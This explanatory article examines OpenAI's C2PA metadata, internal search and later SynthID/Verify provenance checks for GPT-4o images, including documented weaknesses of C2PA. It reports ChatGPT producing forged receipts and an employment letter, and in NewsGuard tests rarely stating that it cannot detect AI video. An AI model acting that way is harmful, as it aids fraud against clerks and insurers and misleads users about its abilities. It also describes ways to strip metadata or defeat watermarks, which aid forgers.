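# OpenAI's C2PA metadata and provenance checks for GPT-4o images

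## What did OpenAI promise for GPT-4o images in March 2025?

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI released a new image generator in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The generator is part of GPT-4o, one of the company's large language models, and developers know it as gpt-image-1. It makes pictures from a written request, uploaded images or both, and some of them look like photographs. At launch, OpenAI said what it would do about provenance, which is information about where a file came from and how someone made or changed it. Provenance doesn't establish whether an image is accurate or misleading, because a real photograph can carry a false caption and a generated diagram can be correct.

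OpenAI made two promises in its launch post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), under the heading "Provenance via C2PA and internal reversible search". C2PA is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body, and also the name of its open standard for signed provenance records inside media files. "All generated images come with C2PA metadata", OpenAI wrote, and this metadata would identify an image as coming from GPT-4o. The company had also built an internal search tool that used "technical attributes of generations to help verify if content came from our model".

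The same day, OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator's safety. A system card is a developer's account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards. Section 2.5 of the addendum reduces the promises to two bullet points: "C2PA metadata on all assets (verifiable origin, industry standard)" and "Internal tooling to help assess whether a certain image is created by our products".

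Anyone can check the claim that all GPT-4o images carry C2PA metadata, because the software for reading C2PA records is public and a single image that arrives from ChatGPT without the metadata would refute it. The claim covers only the file as OpenAI delivers it, not what happens to the metadata afterwards.

"Help verify" and "help assess" commit OpenAI to almost nothing, since even a tool that was right six times in ten would help. OpenAI gave no detection rate or false-alarm rate in either document, did not explain what the "technical attributes" were, and offered outsiders no way to request a search. The post refers to "our model", but the addendum refers to "our products", which would also include OpenAI's other image and video tools.

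### Why origin mattered more with this model

OpenAI's earlier DALL·E image generators could already produce realistic pictures. In the addendum, OpenAI named three capabilities of the new model that brought new risks: it could transform images that users uploaded, produce images that looked like photographs, and follow detailed instructions, including requests for legible text. The company gave the example of someone altering a photograph in a way that harms the person in it.

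One sample prompt in OpenAI's launch post shows how realistic the images could be. It was for a picture of a Toronto farmers' market in the summer of 2006, with the look of a digital camera from that year and a printed timestamp. People usually rely on such cues to date a snapshot, and the model could now produce them on request.

At the same time, OpenAI relaxed its rule on images of public figures. With DALL·E, it had used technical measures meant to block all such images. It allowed images of adult public figures when it launched GPT-4o's image generation, subject to its rules on violence, hateful imagery, erotic content and other material, and let public figures opt out. It reasoned that these images have educational, historical, satirical and political uses. That is a fair reason, but removing the block made it more important to know where pictures of politicians came from.

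The model's legible text caused the first trouble, as users were posting forged documents within days. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* showed fake flight cancellations, bank transfers, university degrees and medical prescriptions. A reporter for Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025) asked ChatGPT for a receipt for two coffees from the Philz chain. The first attempt had no logo and a made-up address, but further prompting improved it, and ChatGPT added the company's logo when asked. It also produced a document showing that Apple had hired someone as a software engineer, with a salary. It refused to copy a New Jersey driver's licence and instead offered a generic ID template that did not look very convincing. The researchers and security firms that Axios consulted had not yet seen a clear case of fraudsters using such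 images.

When journalists asked about the receipts, OpenAI pointed to the two promises. A spokesperson told TechRadar, for its article *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts*, that all images include C2PA metadata, and that the company monitors images on and off its platform and uses "internal tools to verify they were created by our products". The launch documents had said only that such tools "help" verify this. TechRadar's writer objected that exporting an image without its metadata takes one click.

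Accounts clerks and insurers need to know whether a receipt is fake. In March 2025 they could look for metadata, which a forger might have removed, but they could not use OpenAI's internal tool. OpenAI could punish the account holder afterward, which has some value but does not tell the clerk that the receipt is fake.

### Four ways to learn an image's origin

OpenAI's promises used two of the four available methods. Each method has different requirements, and most of the later arguments about OpenAI's images are ultimately about those requirements.

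Signed metadata is a record stored in the image file alongside the pixels. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes an image file as several blocks of data, one for the pixels and others that can hold text about the image. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so C2PA adds a cryptographic signature that lets software detect a forged or altered record. This works only if the image's maker signs the record, the file keeps its metadata until it reaches the recipient, and the recipient's software reads the record and trusts the signer. The recipient can't conclude anything from a missing record, because most images never had one.

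An invisible watermark is a set of slight changes to an image's pixels that a detector can pick up. The maker has to add it before releasing the image, and anyone checking for it needs access to the detector, which the maker may keep private. According to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the best watermarks can withstand cropping, rotation and screenshots. But OpenAI (2024), in a case study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, wrote that motivated adversaries could evade watermarks fairly easily. Both can be right, since a watermark that survives a screenshot may still fail against an attack designed to remove it. OpenAI announced no watermark for GPT-4o images in March 2025; it added one, Google DeepMind's SynthID, in May 2026.

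A classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates from the pixels alone whether a particular generator made an image. It doesn't rely on anything added to the file, so removing metadata doesn't affect it. It must be trained on that generator's output, and presumably retrained when the generator changes. It gives a probability, and it can both miss images the generator made and flag images it didn't make.

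The remaining method is to search the maker's records. The maker computes a fingerprint of each image (a compact code derived from its content), stores it, and later checks whether a picture of unknown origin matches any of the stored codes. YouTube finds copyrighted material this way. The search needs complete records, a matching method that tolerates some cropping and compression, and above all someone with access to the database who is willing to look. OpenAI's internal search tool seems to use this method, but the company hasn't described it in enough detail to be sure. One hint is that OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), which covers its video generator, mentions research into "reverse embedding search". An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises an image, and similar images get similar lists.

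According to the law firm PLMJ, the EU's later code of practice on labelling AI content lets signatories use signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, but treats fingerprinting and logging as supplements that do not meet the legal requirements on their own. By that standard, OpenAI's March 2025 package contained one main method and one supplement.

### The promises before this one

OpenAI had been working towards both promises for almost two years. In July 2023 it signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to develop "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for AI-generated audio and images. That October it described an internal classifier for identifying DALL·E 3 images. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT*, the classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified images in early internal tests, and over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping, resizing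 and JPEG compression. OpenAI added that the classifier could only indicate that an image was likely made by DALL·E, not confirm it.

OpenAI's March 2024 case study for the Partnership on AI explains why the company began with a classifier. OpenAI liked metadata because it is cheap and, in principle, visible to everybody. But even an unsophisticated person could remove it by taking a screenshot, and it was of little use to viewers whose browser or platform did not support it. A classifier would still work on a screenshot, but OpenAI would have to decide who could use it. The company concluded that no current method was a "silver bullet" and that it probably could not meet all its goals at once.

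In January 2023, OpenAI released a classifier for AI-written text. It withdrew the tool that July because its accuracy was low and people might rely on it for serious decisions despite the stated limits. OpenAI concluded that users may overlook such limits and become falsely confident. This experience may partly explain the cautious verbs OpenAI used in 2025, though the company has not said so.

On 6 February 2024, OpenAI announced that images from ChatGPT and from its API, which developers use to access its models, now carried C2PA metadata. Silicon Republic reported that the change would reach mobile users by 12 February and that OpenAI had again warned that metadata was not a complete solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI equips DALL-E 3 with C2PA metadata* explained that images from ChatGPT carried an extra reference to the chatbot so that people could tell them from API images.

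On 7 May 2024 OpenAI joined the steering committee of C2PA. It announced this in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), where it also invited research laboratories and research-oriented journalism non-profits to apply for access to its classifier for detecting DALL·E 3 images, and published error rates from internal tests of an early version. That version recognised about 98% of DALL·E 3 images. It wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.5% of images not made by AI, and about 5–10% of images from other companies' AI models.

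Even at those rates, many of the classifier's flags would be wrong if few of the pictures came from DALL·E 3. If 100 of 10,000 pictures came from DALL·E 3 and the rest involved no AI, the classifier would catch about 98 of the 100. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it would also flag about 50 of the other 9,900, so roughly one flag in three would be wrong. AI images from other companies would add more errors. Outsiders could make this estimate because OpenAI had published the rates, but the rates do not carry over to GPT-4o, which generates images by a different technique from DALL·E's.

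The March 2025 wording most closely follows OpenAI's release of Sora on 9 December 2024. *Sora is here* (2024) promised C2PA metadata on all videos and an internal search tool that used "technical attributes of generations", a phrase OpenAI reused for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o promises did not include the visible watermark that Sora videos had by default, or repeat OpenAI's description of its safeguards as "imperfect". The Sora system card also said that the search tool would help OpenAI's Intelligence & Investigation team judge a video's origin "with high confidence". The GPT-4o addendum neither names the team nor claims high confidence, perhaps because matching still images was harder or because the text was simply shortened. By September 2025, *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) described the ChatGPT image systems as "successful" and said that OpenAI's search tools for Sora had "high accuracy".

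OpenAI was promising a lot by industry standards. In a 2025 audit of 50 widely used image systems, Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable marking in only 19 (38%). ChatGPT was one of the 19, though it still used DALL·E 3 when they tested it.

However, OpenAI did not publish any test of the promises. It did not say how many images left its systems with valid metadata, and it gave no detection or false-positive rate for the search tool, though it had published both rates for the DALL·E 3 classifier ten months earlier. The addendum has fourteen tables of results, but none covers provenance. OpenAI reports, for instance, that with all safeguards on, the system avoided forbidden output in 97.1% of the test conversations derived from outside testers' attacks and complied with 85.6% of the requests it should have accepted. A classifier that looks for photorealistic people in uploaded images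 found 97% of the photorealistic children in its test set. Several tables compare the gender, race and skin tone of people generated by the system and by DALL·E 3.

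## How does the metadata work, and did every image carry it?

Checking software may reject an image's C2PA metadata even if the image left ChatGPT with that metadata. In that case, OpenAI has technically kept its promise, but the metadata does little to help the person checking. Whether the software rejects the metadata depends on what the metadata contains and how the software reads it.

### Inside a manifest

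C2PA calls the signed record in a file a manifest, and companies usually present it to the public as Content Credentials. A manifest contains assertions, which are separate statements about the file. According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), the manifest of a newly generated image needs an assertion that records a "created" action, with the time, the software's name and a code for the type of source. The code for a wholly generated image is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", which means that a trained model made it without directly using existing media as its main input. In C2PA's sample, the software is a fictional program called Fabrikam Text2Image and the time is 14:30 UTC on 15 March 2026.

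Under the rules for edits to an uploaded photograph, the first action in the manifest should be "opened", with a reference to the original, and a later action should describe the AI edit. A manifest written this way would distinguish an altered photograph from a fully generated image. But OpenAI warns on its current help page that a provenance signal alone does not show whether its tools generated or edited the content, or to what extent.

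Another assertion ties the manifest to the picture. It contains a hash, a short code computed from the file's bytes that changes if even one of those bytes changes. The hash can't cover the manifest, because writing the hash into the file would change the bytes it was computed from, so the assertion lists a range of bytes to skip.

The signing software then creates a claim that refers to each assertion, and signs the claim with a private key. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, treats the assertions, the claim and the signature as one unit. If someone edits an assertion, it no longer matches the claim, and if they edit the claim to match, the signature is no longer valid.

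A signature by itself shows only that the holder of some key made it. A certificate links the key to a name, such as OpenAI's, and a certificate authority vouches for that link by signing the certificate. Software called a validator recomputes the hashes, tests the signature against the public key in the certificate, and checks the certificate's authority against a list of trusted authorities. A manifest is "valid" if the hashes and signature hold, and "trusted" if the certificate also traces back to an authority on the list.

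OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, includes a sample of what OpenAI's own checking service reads from the manifest of one of its images:

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| validation_state | trusted | The manifest passed the checks, including the one on the certificate |
| issuer | OpenAI OpCo, LLC | The company that issued the manifest |
| model | gpt-image | The generator, without a version number |
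| generated_at | 2026-07-27T18:34:12Z | The time of generation, in UTC |
| outcome | detected | The service found OpenAI's AI-generation credentials |

The outcome is "detected" only if the manifest is trusted or valid, OpenAI is the issuer, and the actions include AI generation. The "model" value is less specific than OpenAI's launch promise, which named GPT-4o. If real manifests resemble this sample, they show that a picture came from OpenAI's family of image generators but not which model made it.

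Images from the same model can also carry another company's signature. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and its *Content credentials* describes manifests signed with a certificate that traces back to Azure OpenAI. For images from the GPT-image-1 series, the software field reads "Azure OpenAI ImageGen" and the description "AI Generated Image". OpenAI's service can return "not detected" for such an image even when its credentials are valid, because the service does not count manifests from third parties.

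### Who vouched for OpenAI's signature?

In *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates* (2024), the forensic researcher Neal Krawetz traced the certificates behind DALL·E and ChatGPT images to Truepic's root certificate, the top of the chain of trust. Truepic is a company that sells image-authentication technology. It is less clear whether it still filled that role when GPT-4o image generation launched.

C2PA's early adopters relied on an interim trust list, an unofficial arrangement that came before C2PA had a conformance programme for approving products. C2PA now gives its official signing certificates only to products that have passed that programme. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it had "recently" done so, in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Its 2025 images must therefore have used certificates from the older arrangement, which affects how validators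 treat them today.

The interim list has been frozen since 1 January 2026. *Trust lists*, the Content Authenticity Initiative's guide for developers who use C2PA's open-source software, says no new certificates will be added, though existing ones remain valid for older content. A file signed while its certificate was in force should stay valid under the old rules indefinitely. But C2PA makes accepting the interim list optional for validators, so two that both work correctly could give different results for the same ChatGPT picture from 2025.

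Conformance gave OpenAI a place on C2PA's public list of approved products and access to certificates that validators following the official trust list should accept. According to C2PA, approved products must follow the specification and meet a set of security requirements. Conformance makes the metadata easier to trust once it reaches a platform, but no platform has to keep it. OpenAI therefore overstated the effect when it said that conformance gives platforms a trusted way to read and preserve the metadata and makes it possible for provenance to survive beyond the first platform. Conformance also does not change the certificate inside an image that someone downloaded a year earlier.

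### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the manifest, and that the bytes covered by the hash have not changed since. If OpenAI has kept its key secure, this is strong evidence that the file came from OpenAI's systems, much stronger than a classifier's estimate.

Like any provenance information, C2PA metadata doesn't show that the picture is accurate. It also doesn't identify the person who asked for the picture, because OpenAI leaves the user and the prompt out of its provenance signals. A validator uses the signature to check that the signer made the statement, but the statement can still be false, so the reader has to decide whether to believe the signer.

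In an August 2024 update on marking AI-written text, OpenAI wrote that signed metadata has "no false positives". This is roughly right about forgery, since nobody can produce OpenAI's signature by chance, but readers can still draw the wrong conclusion from a real signature. For example, someone could upload a genuine news photograph, ask ChatGPT to sharpen it, and post the result with its credentials as proof that the event was invented. On its current help page, OpenAI more carefully describes a detected signal as a sign that one of its tools "processed" the content.

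### Weaknesses in the standard

The most detailed criticism of C2PA came in April 2026, in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and Krawetz's firm, Hacker Factor. They studied version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and an early version of the conformance programme. They also used formal methods to analyse the protocol mathematically, looking for sequences of messages that break its guarantees. They concluded that C2PA meets neither of its claimed security goals, which are to detect tampering with the credentials and to detect changes to the protected parts of the file. They advised against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

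Most of their published examples involve cameras, and the findings don't all matter equally for OpenAI's images.

Certificate expiry probably matters most. One image from a C2PA pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. This is hard to reconcile with the Content Authenticity Initiative's assurance that content signed before the certificate expires stays valid, but the assurance describes how validators should behave, not what the researchers saw them do. A GPT-4o image from spring 2025 could fail the same way, though the published examples don't include one.

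Any signed image may get contradictory results from different validators. Researchers found that one tool could accept an image that another rejected, and that tools could give different results on whether AI had made it. Someone checking a suspicious ChatGPT image may therefore get a different answer depending on which website they try first.

C2PA lets an outside authority add a signed timestamp showing when the signature existed. Nothing in the signed data refers to this timestamp, so an attacker can replace it, and validators will display the new date without a warning. That could mislead a court or newsroom trying to establish when an OpenAI image first existed. The manifest of a generated image should also contain a time inside the "created" action, and the signature protects this time. The researchers recommend signed times of this kind. OpenAI's "generated_at" value would be safe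 from the attack if it comes from the "created" action, but the source isn't given in OpenAI's guide.

The finding about revoked certificates is serious for cameras but so far hypothetical for OpenAI. The photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI image as if the camera had taken it. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature as valid, while another validator reported it as invalid, and neither indicated that the certificate had been revoked. C2PA made revocation checks optional because querying an authority about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. The researchers answer that validators could download lists of revoked certificates, which are better for privacy, but the specification forbids them.

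An attacker who has a camera can physically access its signing equipment. OpenAI presumably signs images on its own servers, where its key would be harder to steal. If the key did leak, forgers could put OpenAI's signature on real photographs to discredit them, and some validators would keep accepting the key after OpenAI revoked it.

The hash skips some of a file's bytes. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores location data there, and the researchers changed a photograph's location without a validator detecting it. This contradicts C2PA's claim that any tampering with a file or its metadata invalidates the hash and signature. The problem mainly affects photographs, because a generated picture has no camera location to falsify.

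Golaszewski and colleagues also criticised the conformance programme that OpenAI later cited. They said it relies largely on what companies report about their own products and does not examine how the products work or their source code. They reviewed version 0.1 of the programme, so some of this may have changed by the time OpenAI passed. C2PA does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply. It adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 of the specification, in January 2026, but version 2.4, released that April, addressed none of their concerns.

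### Did "all" mean all?

OpenAI first promised C2PA metadata for images made in ChatGPT. On 23 April 2025 it extended the promise to developers in *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025), which said that gpt-image-1 had the same safeguards as the ChatGPT version, including C2PA metadata in generated images. OpenAI also reported that users had made more than 700 million images in ChatGPT in the first week. If a fault had affected one image in a thousand, more than 700,000 of those images would have lacked working credentials. The few public tests can show that faults happened, but there are too few to estimate how often.

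The most useful test comes from Tim Bray, a software developer and photographer who supports C2PA. For a talk he published as *C2PA Investigations* (2025), he ran a ChatGPT-generated picture of a turtle through c2patool, an open-source program for reading manifests. The picture carried credentials with the correct source type, "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", but the manifest failed validation. Bray didn't give a cause, and he tested only one ChatGPT picture. He mentioned that Google's Pixel 10 had also produced invalid credentials until Google fixed the fault a few days earlier.

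At least one ChatGPT image from 2025, the turtle, met the wording of OpenAI's promise because it came with C2PA metadata. But its manifest was invalid, and under OpenAI's 2026 guide, an invalid manifest is not reliable evidence and counts as "not detected".

The evidence that some images had no credentials at all is weaker. In spring 2026, Hamza_Javed posted *C2PA not working on ChatGPT Images* on OpenAI's developer forum, reporting that several pictures he had made in ChatGPT showed "No Content Credential" when checked. The reply said that this was unexpected and had been passed to the team, and it listed possible causes, including a phased rollout, the way he had downloaded the pictures, and metadata being lost later. The thread contains no diagnosis. ChatGPT was running GPT-5.4 by then, so the pictures may have come from a later image generator than GPT-4o's.

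By contrast, another forum user reported in *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?* that an original OpenAI file passed OpenAI's public check with its credentials and SynthID watermark intact. Only the copy they uploaded back into a chat lost its metadata.

Two more threads describe missing or unexpected metadata fields, but probably in older images. In *Questions Regarding OpenAI's Implementation of the C2PA Standard for Generative AI Images*, a master's student asked why a flag called "is_ai_generated" was set to false, and why ChatGPT's images all lacked "claim_generator_info", a field the student believed to be mandatory. The thread appears to predate GPT-4o image generation, so the student was probably looking at DALL·E 3 images. A developer who was certainly using DALL·E 3 reported a missing "digitalSourceType" key, in a thread whose title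 begins *we are using dalle-3 api, and recently we find that the c2pa*. This omission matters more, because C2PA uses the key as the main machine-readable sign that AI made an image. Neither thread is evidence that OpenAI broke its 2025 promise, but they suggest that its manifests had a history of gaps.

### What Sora suggests about the cause

OpenAI made an equally broad promise about Sora 2, and two people found exceptions. One described their tests in a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*. The official checking site and the command-line tool both found no C2PA metadata in videos downloaded with Sora's visible watermark. A video downloaded without the watermark, an option for $200-a-month Pro subscribers, did have the metadata.

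The Decoder found a different exception in early 2026 and reported it in *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. A video saved with Sora's download button carried credentials, but the same video saved by right-clicking and choosing "Save as" did not.

These tests are small, and their results don't fully agree. OpenAI may have changed Sora between them, or the testers may have had different kinds of account. But in both, the metadata depended on how the file left the service, which would make sense if OpenAI attached the manifest to certain downloads and not to every stored copy. The forum reply about ChatGPT images also listed the download method as a possible cause, and OpenAI's help page now says that coverage may vary by "export path". No comparable public test shows the same pattern in ChatGPT's images in 2025, so for them this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

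### The exception for gpt-image-1

OpenAI's wording has become narrower. In June 2026 its help page stated that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API included both C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks. By August, *C2PA in ChatGPT images* referred to "supported images". The current version of the page still has a table in which images from ChatGPT and the API include both signals, but a note underneath excludes API models "planned for imminent deprecation" (soon to be retired) and names gpt-image-1, gpt-image-1.5 and sora-2.

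In April 2025 OpenAI had promised C2PA metadata for gpt-image-1, the GPT-4o generator. As written, the note's exception applies to that metadata too, because the note follows a table of all OpenAI's provenance signals and refers only to API outputs being "covered". OpenAI may have meant to except only SynthID, which it introduced a year after the model's launch and may not have added to older models, but the wording isn't limited to that.

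The exception means that a developer using gpt-image-1 can no longer rely on the help page for either signal, though OpenAI may still be adding the metadata to the model's images. It doesn't apply to pictures made in ChatGPT. Until OpenAI retires the model, any developer with access can check for the metadata by generating a few images and running them through c2patool.

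## How can anyone check whether an image came from OpenAI?

A program like c2patool cannot show where an image came from once its metadata is gone. In March 2025, the only other way to check such images that OpenAI had announced was its internal search tool, which outsiders could not use. Since May 2026, anyone has been able to upload an image to OpenAI Verify, a public page, but it relies on different evidence and is least useful for GPT-4o images from 2025.

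### The internal search tool

OpenAI has still not explained the "technical attributes of generations" that the tool uses, or published the tool's error rates. It also has not said how long it keeps any records it searches, or who may ask for a search.

OpenAI's documents about Sora suggest that the ChatGPT tool is also a reverse-image search. In Sora's December 2024 system card, OpenAI described a "reverse video search tool" for its own investigators and listed fingerprinting among its provenance methods. It also hoped that NGOs and research organisations would help test its "internal reverse image tool". In September 2025, OpenAI said that its reverse-image and audio search for Sora built on systems from ChatGPT image generation, and it repeated this in *Creating with Sora safely* (March 2026).

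If so, OpenAI probably keeps a fingerprint or embedding of each image it generates. These would take little storage. If each embedding had 1,000 two-byte numbers, the embeddings for the 700 million images from the first week would need about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

False matches would be harder to avoid. If an unrelated picture had a one-in-a-billion chance of matching any single record, a search through 700 million records would still produce at least one false match about half the time. OpenAI could require a closer match, but the tool would then miss more cropped or altered copies. Photographs edited with ChatGPT are another problem, because the original and the edited version look alike and so have similar embeddings. A search for the original might return the edited version, and a careless investigator could conclude that ChatGPT made both.

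"Technical attributes" could also mean traces that the generator leaves in the pixels. The tool would then be closer to the classifier OpenAI built for DALL·E 3 images, and it would not need stored records. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* refers to "internal detection tools", which fits this reading. But "search" is an odd word for a classifier, and OpenAI may well use both methods. All of this is inferred from a few phrases.

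The launch post, the first Sora system card and the September 2025 post don't describe any case where the tool identified a particular image, whether for OpenAI, a journalist or the police. The closest thing to a documented use is the spokesperson's general statement to TechRadar that OpenAI uses internal tools to verify images.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses the tool. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, lists "internal tooling" alongside a new invisible watermark. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from 8 September, lists C2PA and SynthID but not internal tooling. OpenAI may have retired the tool or just stopped mentioning it.

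### Do the pixels give GPT-4o images away?

Outsiders can at least test whether other detectors recognise GPT-4o images from their pixels. Two studies appear to give opposite answers.

In *GPT-ImgEval*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran seven detectors on GPT-4o images soon after the launch. OpenAI did not yet offer the generator through its API, so they wrote scripts that entered prompts into ChatGPT and saved the images. In their results table, only FakeVLM is over 95% accurate, at 99.60%, although they write that most of the detectors were. Effort reached 94.75% and DRCT 88.24%, and the other four scored between 73.81% and 78.25%.

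The evidence for their explanation is also inconsistent. They noticed that GPT-4o returned a sharp picture even when they gave it a blurry one and asked for no changes. They suspected a built-in upscaling step that leaves detectable traces. As support, they cited 99% accuracy for NPR, a detector designed to find such traces, but their table lists its accuracy as 78.25%.

In *Need We Teach Foundation Models What is a Generative Image?*, Chen and Zhang (2026) report that the seven existing detectors in their full comparison scored between 0.414 and 0.549 on the same generator, under its API name, gpt-image-1. These scores are AUCs rather than accuracies. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI image a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. Chen and Zhang's own method, Lightning, scored 0.666,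 and only six of the 34 generators they tested were harder for it.

Most of the gap probably comes from the detectors' training data. Yan and colleagues mostly used detectors that their developers had trained on GenImage, a large collection of AI-generated and real images. Chen and Zhang used detectors trained only on videos with manipulated faces, to see how they would handle unfamiliar material. The detector Effort was 94.75% accurate in the first study, but in the second, after training on face forgeries, its AUC was 0.519. The studies also used different test images and metrics, so nobody can calculate exactly how much of the drop is due to training.

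A detector with suitable training can therefore probably recognise many GPT-4o images, at least when the files come straight from ChatGPT. Yan and colleagues used simple prompts, such as a photo of a banana, so their results may not apply to forged receipts. Both studies measured only whether detectors could separate AI images from real ones, so these detectors can't be used to determine whether a picture came from OpenAI or from Google. Neither study tested OpenAI's tool.

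### OpenAI Verify and SynthID

On 19 May 2026 OpenAI released a preview of OpenAI Verify and announced that images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API would carry Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark as well as C2PA metadata. On 31 July it added an API that lets developers run the same checks from their own software.

OpenAI has not published how the SynthID detector determines whether an image has a watermark, how often it misses one, or how often it reports one that isn't there. Google also marks its images with SynthID, so OpenAI's check must distinguish the two companies' watermarks, but OpenAI does not explain how.

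In the Images 2.0 system card, OpenAI called its watermark "content-specific" but did not name SynthID. If the watermark was SynthID, its signal may depend on the image that carries it, which would make it harder for a forger to copy the watermark from a ChatGPT image onto a real photograph.

OpenAI announced SynthID watermarking after ChatGPT had already moved on to Images 2.0. A picture made with GPT-4o in 2025 therefore normally has no watermark for OpenAI Verify to find, and the result depends entirely on whether the file still has valid metadata.

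### Reading a result

For an image, the API gives separate results for C2PA and SynthID, with no overall verdict. OpenAI's developer guide includes a complete sample. Its C2PA part, shown in the earlier table, has a trusted manifest from OpenAI.

| Line | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| object | content_provenance_check | The type of response |
| created_at | 1778000000 | The time of the check, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
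| C2PA: outcome | detected | The manifest meets OpenAI's three conditions |
| SynthID: outcome | not_detected | The detector did not find the watermark |
| SynthID: model | null | No information about the generator |
| SynthID: generated_at | null | No information about the time of generation |

OpenAI evidently made the sample up, because the time of the check works out as 5 May 2026, before the image's date of 27 July. The sample still illustrates the rule, since the C2PA metadata alone is enough to link the image to OpenAI even though the detector found no watermark. If the check had found a watermark but no C2PA metadata, the watermark would be enough, but the user might not learn the model or the date.

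The C2PA outcome is "not_detected" if a file fails any of three conditions: a trusted or valid manifest, OpenAI as issuer, and an AI-generation action. A file can therefore get this result because it has no manifest, a damaged manifest, or valid credentials from another company. Developers can often tell these cases apart by reading the "validation_state" and "issuer" lines, which is worth doing because a damaged manifest may be a sign of tampering.

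Accepting manifests that are valid but not trusted probably helps with older images, whose certificates came from the interim arrangement. It could also be a weakness, because anyone can create a certificate with OpenAI's name on it and sign a file with it. OpenAI may have a safeguard against this, but it doesn't describe one in the guide. On its current help page, OpenAI mentions only a "trusted" manifest.

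A "not detected" result does not establish who made the image. According to *Content Provenance Checks*, OpenAI's technical reference for the API, an OpenAI image can get this result if its metadata is missing or shows signs of tampering, if its watermark has degraded, or if it came from an older model or was made before OpenAI used these signals. The image could also come from another company's AI.

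Checks through the API are free, but OpenAI strictly limits how many each organisation can run, partly because unlimited checks would help people remove the watermark. They could alter a picture slightly, check it, and repeat until the result changed to "not_detected". OpenAI forbids this. It considers requests for higher limits from newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators, but currently not from businesses that want to prevent fraud. An insurer, for example, can check a few suspicious receipts but not every claim.

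### From "generated" to "processed"

OpenAI has become more careful about what a positive result means. In June 2026, it wrote on its help page that if the tool found either signal, the image "was generated by OpenAI tools", and that errors were rare. In a later version, it referred to content "generated or exported by OpenAI". It now says only that one of its tools likely "processed" the file.

The difference matters most for edited photographs. Suppose a tenant photographs a damp wall, asks ChatGPT to brighten the picture, and sends it to the landlord, who uploads it to OpenAI Verify. Under the June wording, the landlord could say that AI had generated the picture, but now he can say only that an OpenAI tool probably processed it. The current wording is fairer to the tenant, but it doesn't help the landlord find out whether ChatGPT added the damp.

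A full C2PA manifest might help because it can list an image's edits, which the SynthID watermark can't do. OpenAI also doesn't specify which actions count as "AI generation" under its C2PA rule, so an edited photograph might fail the C2PA check and still pass the SynthID check.

With GPT-4o, editing an image is hard to separate from generating one. Yan and colleagues found that the model regenerated the whole image even when the user selected a small area with ChatGPT's brush tool, and that colours and details could change outside that area. Even when they asked for no changes, it sometimes cropped the picture or altered its proportions. A photograph that GPT-4o has "brightened" is therefore a new picture based on the old one, and the differences might matter to a court or insurer.

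### Small trials, and a chatbot that couldn't check

iGeeksBlog's *I tested OpenAI's image verification tool with ChatGPT and Gemini images* describes a trial with three images. OpenAI Verify identified both of the ChatGPT images and found no OpenAI signal in the third, a portrait from Google's Gemini. For one ChatGPT image it found the SynthID watermark but no Content Credentials, which the writer did not explain. The watermark was at least doing the job for which OpenAI had added it.

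Counting the original file that a forum user checked, the tool correctly identified all three OpenAI images in these trials. This is encouraging but very weak evidence, because a tool that recognised only half of OpenAI's images would still get all three right one time in eight. Neither tester reported trying a real photograph, so the trials don't show how often the tool wrongly links one to OpenAI.

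Before OpenAI Verify existed, some people presumably asked ChatGPT whether an image came from OpenAI. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested this method for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, using videos rather than images. They made 20 videos with Sora, removed the visible watermarks, and asked ChatGPT two questions about each. ChatGPT failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 37 of the 40 tests.

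NewsGuard did not separately test whether ChatGPT could recognise its own content, because OpenAI did not claim that it could. OpenAI's Niko Felix confirmed to NewsGuard that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether ...". ChatGPT's answers mentioned this limitation in only 2.5% of the tests. Google had built a SynthID check for its own images into Gemini, which recognised all five Google images that NewsGuard tried.

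### The European rules

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires AI providers to mark generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form from 2 August 2026. OpenAI released its public image check less than three months before that date, but has not given the Act as the reason.

OpenAI cites the Act on its help page as the reason it watermarks ChatGPT's text in the EU, a change it announced on 5 October. Its image marking is less directly connected to the Act. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, and in an earlier version of the page it cited its commitments under the code in describing its goal of extending provenance signals to all types of content.

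### Does the public check use the internal search?

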